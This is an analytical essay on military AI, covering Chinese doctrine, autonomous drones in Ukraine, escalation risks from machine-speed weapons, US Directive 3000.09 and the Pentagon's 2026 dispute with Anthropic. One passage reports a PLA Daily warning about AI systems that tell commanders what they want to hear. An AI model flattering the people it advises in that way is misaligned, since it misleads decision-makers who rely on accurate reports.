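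Chinese officers write a lot about "intelligentized" warfare, their term for war in which AI runs through sensing, command and weapons, and they disagree about it. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that they expect people and machines to routinely make decisions together. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, some writers think AI will speed up Boyd's whole loop and favour whoever moves first. CSBA, a Washington think tank, reports that others expect autonomous systems to gradually replace front-line soldiers, especially in the air. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese strategists care more about paralysing an opponent's networks than about lethal attacks by autonomous weapons. If that is right, the PLA may want lethal autonomous weapons less than American planners suppose.

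The army also displays armed robots. OECD's *China Deploys Armed AI 'Wolf Robots' in Urban Combat Training* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the army used "wolf robots" with missiles and grenade launchers in an urban combat exercise in March 2026, and calls the robots autonomous. Eleven years earlier, Defense One described armed ground robots from the Harbin Institute of Technology at a Beijing conference. Spectators can't tell from watching a robot fire a grenade whether a soldier approved the shot.

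Chinese experts' worries are more revealing than the official statements because the experts often write for colleagues in journals. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, in which officers, defence engineers and academics discussed the obstacles to using AI in war. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, found Chinese defence experts worried that AI would make military crises harder for Beijing to control. In 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI systems that tell commanders what they want to hear, according to the South China Morning Post. These worries do not amount to a decision to hold back, and the writers CSET studied also see AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

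This public record does not show whether any Chinese weapon attacks people without approval. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI because they lack reliable access to the information.

### Do authoritarian governments automate sooner?

If Work's 2015 hypothesis is right, authoritarian governments will remove the human sooner than democracies will, because they distrust people.

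The order of events counts against him. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukraine tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that they killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. That was more than six months before the V2U's first known use in combat. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number of drones at ten and quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He was speaking at a press event two years later and had products to sell, so the claim needs confirmation. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, also told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.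 Israel, which built the Harpy, is a democracy.

Russia's reasons don't fit the hypothesis well either. Jamming cuts its drones off, and drone pilots on both sides have become prime targets. CSIS says Russia plans to have nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, most of them operators and technicians, which a government that wanted to rely less on people would be unlikely to do. Unlike the Soviet scheme that Work cited, which was designed from the top, the Molniya began in the garages of volunteer engineers. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, has praised this decentralised way of working.

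The evidence from China gives the hypothesis more support. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers and the army's turn to AI both happened because Xi does not fully trust his army's competence and hopes that machines can compensate for its commanders. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* found that the PLA aims for highly centralised decision-making.

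But a ruler who distrusts his officers has reason to want software at headquarters that tracks every unit and proposes orders, because it gives him more control over them. That reason doesn't extend to a weapon at sea that fires without permission, which would reduce his control. If a Chinese drone boat sank an American ship because its software misjudged a manoeuvre, Xi could find himself in a war he had not chosen, and no loyal officer would have had a chance to prevent it. The fear of losing control that Bresnick found among Chinese experts is a reason for an authoritarian ruler to keep the decision to fire with a person who answers to him.

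Hill and Gerras pointed out that machines do not stage coups, but a ruler who replaces pilots with software still has to trust the people who load its target lists and hold its passwords.

A ruler's caution should therefore depend on how much a mistake would harm him. When a V2U with a three-kilogram warhead hits the wrong lorry in Ukraine, the Kremlin loses very little, and CSIS notes that it has kept using the drone despite civilian casualties. The same government might be much stricter about an anti-ship missile in the Baltic. This version of Work's idea fits the evidence better, but it is no longer specifically about authoritarian states, since Ukraine also tried its drones first on the front line, where the people in danger were Russian soldiers.

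### How an outsider could know

Captured weapons are the best evidence about Russia. If a recovered drone has neither an antenna nor the fibre-optic cable that some pilots steer through, nobody could have approved its attack at the last moment. If it has either, it is still unclear, as with a captured Altius, what its owners let it do. Evidence from wreckage also goes out of date, since a description of the V2U written in July 2025 would have been wrong by October. Ukraine has wreckage to study because Russia fires so many drones at it, but the United States is not at war with China and has no such supply.

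Even after a weapon has been used in battle, it can be unclear whether a human controlled it. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Libyan government's forces had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to be a fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

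A weapon's reaction time can also be evidence of whether a person approves its shots. If it regularly fires a tenth of a second after a target appears, nobody is approving them. If it waits ten seconds, a person may be deciding, or the software may be slow, or the owners may have added a pause. Reaction time can therefore sometimes prove that the human is absent, but never that one is present.

Spies or intercepted messages could reveal the orders, which cannot be recovered from wreckage. But a government may lose its source if it publishes such evidence, so allies and voters usually have to take its word.

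Doctrine is the easiest evidence to get but the hardest to interpret. For example, a 2025 essay on AI and war appeared in the forum section of PLA Daily. According to the notes to its English version, *PLA Daily Translation*, the newspaper's editors check articles for agreement with military and party positions. An article in the forum section shows what an officer may argue in public, but not what a missile crew has orders to do.

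These kinds of evidence should change an analyst's estimate by very different amounts. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival lets a certain weapon fire without approval. A parade of armed robots would be only slightly more likely if the rival did, say 1.1 times as likely, so it should raise the estimate only to 32 per cent. A wreck with no antenna or cable, and with software trained to recognise lorries, might be twenty times as likely if the rival did, which would raise the estimate to about 90 per cent.

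### Assuming the worst

Military planners have a reason to skip that calculation. If they overestimate a rival, they waste money, but if they underestimate it, they may lose a war, so they prepare for the worst. This is sensible when they decide which defences to buy, but it causes trouble when the assumption turns into a belief about what the rival has already done. In the stag hunt, a country keeps human control if it thinks its rival probably will too. A planner who always assumes the worst sets that probability at zero, and so makes the same choice under a policy of conditional restraint as under no restraint.

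Russia and Ukraine already describe each other as having removed the human. In September 2026 Russian security sources told the news agency TASS that Ukrainian drones with AI often fly deep into Russia without an operator's control. Lenta.ru's *ВСУ доверили удары по России ИИ* (2026) reported the claim under a headline saying that Ukraine had entrusted its strikes to AI, but a drone that flies without an operator does not necessarily choose its own target. The Molfar study contrasts Russia with a "civilised world" that keeps a human in the loop, although Ukraine had reportedly tried taking the human out two years earlier.

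Washington and Beijing do something similar. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on tools that would search China's power grids for weaknesses. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had justified them as a response to China's "lack of guardrails". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States was the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The exchange was about hacking, not weapons, but a Chinese planner could justify an autonomous drone in the same way, by citing a lack of guardrails in the United States.

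He would have plenty of material. He could read that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let its AI serve in autonomous weapons. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that dispute alongside Jiang Bin's warning. He could also read that the Pentagon wants tens of billions of dollars for autonomous warfare. According to Just Security, American policy is most naturally read as not currently authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying any. Michael did say that letting a machine decide to kill was "not even close", but Beijing is no better able to verify that than Washington is to verify what Jiang Bin says.

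## Whether machine-speed weapons make escalation more likely

Suppose the planner who assumes the worst is right, and the rival has removed human control from its weapons, which now win the fights that speed decides. If his own country does the same, it will lose fewer ships and aircraft once fighting begins. But the country could still be less safe, because fighting may begin more often or spread further when both sides' weapons fire without human approval.

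Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side gains by striking first and neither is pushed into war by accident. Machine-speed weapons could make a crisis less stable through accidents or fear.

### An accident in a strait

If two navies patrol the same strait during a crisis with armed drone boats that return fire without permission, one false alarm could start a battle. The software on one boat might mistake sunlight flashing off a wave for a missile launch and fire at the supposed attacker. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes this kind of error. The other side's boats would detect a real missile and shoot back, and the first side's boats would then detect several real missiles. Apart from the first false reading, all the software would have worked as designed. The first officer to look at a screen would see a battle already under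 way and could not tell that an error had started it.

Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how heavily each side replies. Suppose each replies with 20 per cent more fire than it received. After one round, in which both sides reply once, the fire is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as heavy, and after ten rounds it is 38 times as heavy. If each replies with 20 per cent less, ten rounds reduce the fire to about 1 per cent of its starting level. Speed changes only how long the rounds take. Ten rounds last one minute if each reply takes three seconds, and five hours if each takes fifteen minutes, which is long enough for the two governments to telephone each other.

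A force can therefore be fast without being escalatory, provided its software returns less fire than it receives. But sensor errors can defeat this restraint. If decoys and explosions make each side's sensors count three missiles for every two real ones, a reply meant to be 20 per cent smaller than the attack will be 20 per cent larger.

Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example of automated escalation. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program kept its price just below its competitor's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Either rule would have been fine against a human seller, but together they raised both prices with every round of changes.

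### The flash crash of May 2010

Their more serious example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a large investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are bets on the level of the whole market. The program kept its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and, within seconds, sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent, and most of that fall took only minutes.

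Armed forces share several of the conditions that made the crash possible. Each company's rule seemed reasonable on its own, but nobody had tested all the rules together because competitors keep them secret. Altmann and Sauer stress that two hostile militaries can't rehearse with each other, so neither can know how its drones will behave when they meet the other's. Deception is another shared danger. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders' programs with orders he meant to cancel, although economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. A third country might similarly try to trick two automated navies.

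The comparison does not extend to how the crash ended. The exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices had largely recovered within about twenty minutes. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers that the authorities had set up, but the market-wide ones did not trigger that day. They are still right on their main point, that two hostile states have no authority above them like the exchange, which traders accept can stop all of them at once. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's trades, but states cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

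A battle is easier to contain than a market in two other respects. Programs can trade as long as somebody has money, but a drone boat runs out of missiles, and the missiles take time to fly. A fight between forces hundreds of kilometres apart would last many minutes even if every decision were instant. A boat that stops firing also makes the exchange smaller, whereas when many firms' programs shut themselves down during the crash, they made it worse by removing buyers. Each navy can therefore build a circuit breaker into its own weapons without anyone else's agreement, although it runs a risk if the attack is real.

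Altmann and Sauer also compare the danger with the false alarms of the Cold War. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Officers could double-check such alarms because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, while drones facing each other across a strait might leave only a few seconds. Even officers who have time to question a warning may not do so. The Patriot crews of 2003 had some time but trusted their system.

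A deadly mistake does not always lead to war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said the pilot had made a mistake, and the United States accepted the explanation. A single attack by one aircraft is fairly easy to explain as a mistake. Leaders would find it much harder to accept an apology after a minute of automatic fire had sunk ships on both sides, particularly if each side's records showed the other shooting first.

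### Fear of being struck first

Fear of losing quickly could start a war even if every weapon worked perfectly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging military technology, made this argument in a 2019 article called *When Speed Kills*. Horowitz (2026) makes it again for nuclear-armed states in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A government that expects to fight at machine speed may fear losing so quickly that it will have no time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then authorise field commanders to launch them, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either step makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In NTI's *Risky Business*, a report on a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, Horowitz adds that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat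 as well as a quicker victory.

A simple calculation shows how this fear works. Suppose a country would suffer 40 units of harm in a war it started, 100 if its rival struck first, and none if both held back. Striking first then looks better once the country puts the chance of an attack above 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. If faster weapons raise the harm from being struck first to 160, the threshold drops to 25 per cent. The rival can do the same sum, so each side's lower threshold gives the other more reason to expect an attack.

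Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make attacking first more attractive because they put no pilots at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to stop in large swarms. Ukraine's Spiderweb raid partly supports this. Small drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers on their airfields, including some of types that can carry nuclear weapons, but human operators had chosen the targets. Bombers parked in the open are exposed to cheap drones whether or not a person approves each strike, so requiring that approval would not remove this reason to attack first.

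Unmanned aircraft can also calm a crisis because they put no pilots at risk. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead. Altmann and Sauer write that war games had confirmed that unmanned systems make leaders more willing to use force. The Iranian case suggests that these systems can also make leaders less eager to retaliate for a loss, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

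### Defences that buy time

The same calculation supports automatic defence. If a ship's guns and interceptors shoot down most of an attack, a country loses less by being struck first. If it lost 50 units instead of 100, it would have to be 80 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. A captain who trusts his defences can let a suspicious aircraft come closer while he finds out what it is. The *Stark* had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had not set it to fire by itself. If the gun had stopped the missiles, the two governments would have had far less to settle.

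Horowitz (2026) argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner leaves leaders more time to consider their response. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and confirming the launch takes four, leaders have six minutes to decide. If software confirms it in one, they have nine. This advantage disappears if commanders shoot sooner instead of using the extra minutes to deliberate.

He also thinks that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will behave foolishly. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders usually dislike giving up control over escalation. In his view, the states most likely to take dangerous risks with automation are those that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

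The Soviet Union built, or at least designed, an automatic system called Perimeter, partly to give its leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to reassure their own leaders. A leader who was sure of retaliation even after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but in the usual version people still had to carry out the final step of a launch.

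A shield over a whole country can alarm its rivals, because its owner might strike first and count on the shield to block whatever the victim had left. This fear was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. A gun that protects one ship threatens nobody a few miles away, but the interceptors in orbit that Michael described are closer to a national shield. China could respond by building more missiles or by planning to launch them earlier.

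Horowitz suggests that the danger may also change with experience. He describes people trusting a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally as much as its performance justifies. He thinks the risk to stability is greatest in the first stage. Armed forces learn how far to trust software by using it, but major powers almost never fight each other. A navy might know very well how its drones perform in exercises but not know how they would interact with a rival's.

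### A blockade that fires by itself

Some strategists see an advantage in weapons that nobody can stop. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a leader makes a nuclear threat more credible by giving a computer control of the launch, since fear of the consequences would not stop a computer from carrying out the threat.

Horowitz applies this idea to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy sent warships to stop Soviet vessels from bringing weapons to Cuba. In his alternative version, which the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells, the American ships carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If Moscow knows this, it can no longer hope that Kennedy will lose his nerve. The Soviet captain alone decides whether the shooting starts, so in theory he is more likely to turn back.

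An American threat to put naval guns on automatic works only if Moscow believes it. Outsiders cannot check a software setting, which is also a problem for a treaty, so the Soviets might conclude that the threat was a bluff. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, compared such threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees him do it. A navy that puts its guns on automatic also gives up control, but its adversary cannot see that it has done so. The Americans could sink an empty ship as a demonstration, but that would prove only that the automatic mode works, not that it is on.

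If Moscow doesn't believe the threat, the automatic blockade is worse than a human one. A Soviet captain who expects the Americans to hesitate may cross the line, and if he does, the guns will fire. The Soviets could create the same problem by sending crewless ships that nobody could order to turn back.

Kennedy also used discretion well where automatic guns would have left him none. On 25 October his ships stopped the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* by radio, accepted its crew's statement that it carried only oil, and let it through. Automatic guns would have had to either sink the tanker or let through any ship whose crew said the same.

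Turkey later adopted something like an automatic rule, though pilots enforced it. In 2012 it declared that it would treat military aircraft approaching from Syria as threats. In November 2015 its fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had been in Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. Russia denied that the bomber had entered it. The public rule had not kept the bomber away, and Russia then imposed sanctions that lasted for months.

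### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which players switched their systems between autonomous settings to show resolve. It also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. If both findings hold in real crises, a government would show resolve by choosing the setting that left it least able to stop such escalation.

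The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because putting its own people in danger shows that a government cares about the outcome. Wong and her colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. In the strait, a captain might guess why the other navy had stopped shooting, while software that only counts missiles might treat the pause as a good moment to attack.

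RAND calls the work exploratory. One game can show that speed could cause unintended escalation, but it can't show how often that would happen or whether slower weapons would have prevented it in the same crisis. Wargame designers also decide how simulated weapons behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. Players who know nobody will die may also take risks that a president would not.

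A better test would run the same crisis many times and require human approval in only some of the games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial with a similar design, run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, but not how fast anyone's weapons reacted. Games in which language models choose whether to escalate test the models' choices, not the effect of speed. Horowitz (2026) concluded that no empirical evidence settled whether AI would make nuclear crises more or less stable.

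### Keeping a fast fight small

The most useful limit may be on what a weapon can shoot at without permission. An interceptor that destroys a missile over the sea kills nobody and gives the other side little reason to retaliate. Return fire at the ship that launched the missile kills sailors. A navy can let software intercept at full speed and still require an officer's approval for return fire. Under that rule, the boat in the strait would have fired only an interceptor at a flash of sunlight, and the exchange would have ended there. The drawback is that a real attacker might launch again while the officer decides. Carrying more interceptors would reduce that danger, until the attacker could afford more missiles than the navy could afford interceptors.

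A navy that automates return fire can still limit the number of shots. Its software might fire back twice and then wait for a person, which would stop the growth in the earlier calculation after one or two rounds, whatever the other side did.

Time limits on weapons go back at least to a 1907 treaty that allows navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour after the navy loses control of them. Navies did not reliably observe the treaty's rules in either world war, so it is better evidence that such limits are technically possible than that states will respect them. A country can still choose to limit its own drones, because a drone that shuts down after an hour can't keep attacking long after a ceasefire.

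Geographic limits would prevent a different kind of mistake. On 8 October 1950, during the Korean War, two American jet pilots got lost and attacked a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, and Moscow did not retaliate. Software that blocks firing outside a set boundary would have prevented the attack, but only if it had an accurate position, and an enemy can prevent that by jamming satellite navigation.

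A boundary also restrains leaders only as long as they choose to respect it. In 1982 Britain declared a zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands in which it would attack Argentine ships. It then sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 people. This did not break a promise, because Britain had warned Argentina that it might attack elsewhere.

Altmann and Sauer mention that the leading powers could agree to keep their swarms apart and to bar autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state able to build such swarms would accept these limits, because it would lose too much military capability. A ban on attacking nuclear weapons might be easier to agree on than they suggest, because a country that found drones near its missile silos might launch the missiles. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, still held that regulation was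 imperative because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits, though nobody has measured those risks.

Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and about accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime and admits that one side would struggle to prove that a software failure was an accident. He judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. It did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

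Hotlines have a better record. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to help. Without the message, Moscow might have taken the flights for an American intervention in the war between Israel and its neighbours. Such a message takes minutes at best, so it could not stop a one-minute exchange between drone boats. It could stop leaders from ordering the next attack, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

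## What American rules required, and how they changed by 2026

The United States did not require a human in the loop for conventional weapons, so it had no such requirement to drop. Work assumed otherwise when he asked about faster Terminators, and so have most people in the debate since. Officials, senators and reporters who refer to such a rule usually mean Directive 3000.09, but the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, has written that the omission was intentional.

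Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of U.S. nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

### What the directive asks of a weapon

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in battle. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed machines, unguided munitions and mines. Selva and Work made similar exceptions in public. Both thought software could respond to a cyber-attack by itself, and Selva did not count a mine as a robot that decides to kill.

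For the weapons it covers, the Pentagon's policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase in the new version without clarifying it. No single level of judgement would suit both a torpedo in mid-ocean and a drone over a town, but a standard that almost any weapon can meet does little to restrain anyone.

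Horowitz's examples show how broadly the phrase can apply. A sailor who switches a Phalanx to automatic exercises judgement, as did the commander who authorised the gun's use. Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile, fired where the enemy is jamming communications, that finds its own target by computer vision and cannot be recalled. He counts the order to use force and the decision to launch as human judgement, as with today's radar-guided missiles. His harder case is a future robot aircraft that a commander sends to hunt enemy bombers. The commander would be responsible for every missile it fired. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would need much closer oversight because it would meet a greater variety of targets and situations. On this reading, the Harpy also meets the standard, provided that somebody sends it to a sensible place.

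Some of the directive's other requirements are more definite. Testers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more instructions. Operators must be able to see what it is doing and switch its functions on and off. The limits on time and area do the most to keep the decision with a human, for the same reason that a five-minute permission for a base's laser is safer than one that lasts all night. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intended a drone to search a province for a week would still comply.

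Its drafters also accepted some risk of failure, writing that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. Suppose the Navy wants a drone boat that hunts enemy missile boats in a strait where jamming will cut off its operators. Engineers can build and test prototypes without approval, because the directive does not regulate research. Before formal development, when the prototype becomes a programme that the Pentagon intends to buy, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have done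 a preliminary review.

Before the boat enters service, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. For this approval, they need test results and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the software if it misbehaves. If the Navy later substantially changes the boat's algorithms, targets or area of operation, the whole process starts again.

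Horowitz calls this a simple checklist that mostly repeats requirements any weapon must meet anyway. He is right that it contains no prohibition, since the officials can refuse a weapon but the directive does not require them to refuse any particular kind.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an "urgent military need". Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by the three officials, and so are supervised defences, such as the Phalanx, that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. Equipment that uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against machines is also exempt.

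Two of the main figures in the public dispute had roles in this process in 2016. The 2012 version gave the three approvals to the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for acquisition, who in 2016 was Frank Kendall. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, could waive the review. Work's statement that "we will not delegate lethal authority" therefore described what he and his colleagues intended to approve, not a rule, and their successors were free to decide differently.

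Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. In 2023 a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The refusal might mean that reviews had begun, or only that the press office had become more careful.

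An adversary's conduct could therefore persuade three officials to approve a weapon they would have refused a year earlier, without any change of policy and perhaps without the public ever learning of it.

### The requirement that officials kept describing

Senator Peters told Selva in 2017 that the Pentagon required a human in the decision loop, and Selva answered as if it did. In June 2026 a defence official made a similar claim to the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Nothing in the directive's text supports this. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had said in April that AI does not make lethal decisions, but that is a claim about practice and could be true even if no rule required it.

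Horowitz thinks the confusion comes from mixing up two loops. A person always authorises the use of force in an operation as a whole, but often does not authorise each shot. If the official meant the operation, his statement is true of every weapon ever fired, including a Harpy. If he meant the shot, the Phalanx has been a counterexample since 1980. A listener who takes a statement about the operation as a promise about each shot will believe the policy guarantees more human control than it does.

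The misunderstanding may have restrained the armed forces more than the directive did. Horowitz reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, and that this belief still discourages officers from developing them. Officers are unlikely to propose a weapon they think is forbidden, which might help explain why no weapon had needed a review by 2019. Horowitz helped write the current version, so he has a reason to argue that it isn't an obstacle, but anyone can check his main claim by reading the text. He wants officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of loops.

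### What the 2023 revision changed

Officials gave mostly bureaucratic reasons for the 2023 revision. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Horowitz told reporters at the time that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the official announcement, also mentioned changes in the department and in the world. In 2025 Horowitz gave another reason, that the war in Ukraine had shown how easily jamming defeats remotely piloted weapons. The war may explain some of the revision's content.

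The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a permanent working group to guide officials through the process. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the new version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He told Breaking Defense that the original had not explained how to start a review or whom to ask. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought commanders and project managers would see the clearer procedure as permission to go ahead.

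| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those on the crewed ship or at the crewed base they protect | Also those elsewhere on a network, and those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| What these defences may target | Anything except people | Equipment |
| Armed drone that loses its link | Exempt only if it cannot then pick a new target | Exempt only if it has no autonomous mode |
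| Military member of the review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The missing exception for legal review probably changes little, because other parts of the directive and other Pentagon rules still require lawyers to examine every weapon. The rule for a drone that loses its link also changed mainly in wording. A drone that can choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it would need a review under either version.

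The wider exemption for defence matters more. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have a gun that fires by itself at enemy vehicles without senior approval, as long as somebody supervises it. The exemption allows only equipment as targets, but Kallenborn noted that tanks usually have people inside.

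### Whether interceptors in orbit were already allowed

Directive 3000.09 bans no type of autonomous weapon, so from 2012 onwards it permitted an interceptor in orbit that fired without human approval if three officials agreed to the weapon. Such an interceptor might also qualify for the exemption from senior review. Michael's case for acting within 90 seconds of a Chinese missile launch therefore did not require a change in the rules, although it sounded like an argument for one.

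To be exempt, such a weapon must meet several conditions. It must attack equipment, which includes missiles. The attack it stops must be massed or too urgent to wait, and ninety seconds is urgent. An operator must be able to end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which he could do if engineers let him divert the interceptor in flight.

Two conditions are harder to meet. The weapon must provide "local defense", and it must protect a crewed platform or an installation with people in it. Since 2023 it no longer has to be located with what it protects, so being in space does not by itself rule out an interceptor. But few people would call shooting down a missile over China local defense. Nobody can be sure so early in the flight where the missile is going, or which installation the interceptor is defending. The weapon would probably need the full review, in which Michael's office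 holds one of the three votes at the first stage.

Either way, existing policy did not prevent the Pentagon from building this defence. Michael was arguing against a company's terms of use.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to adopt a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. NOTUS reported that his stated aim that month was faster adoption across an "AI-first" force. The order dealt with contracts and did not change the directive. But if a supplier must allow any lawful use, and American policy forbids no type of autonomous weapon, the supplier must allow its model to run autonomous weapons.

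Anthropic's safeguards barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused to remove these safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. These included designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

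In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

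Anthropic had wanted a stricter limit on fully autonomous weapons than the United States had set for itself. In court, the government's argument rested on the risk that a supplier could alter military software in wartime, not on enemies or reaction times. That worry is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a program that only scheduled fuel deliveries. A government could insist on full control of its software and still require a person to approve every strike. The dispute mixed these two issues because the supplier was the one trying to impose the limit.

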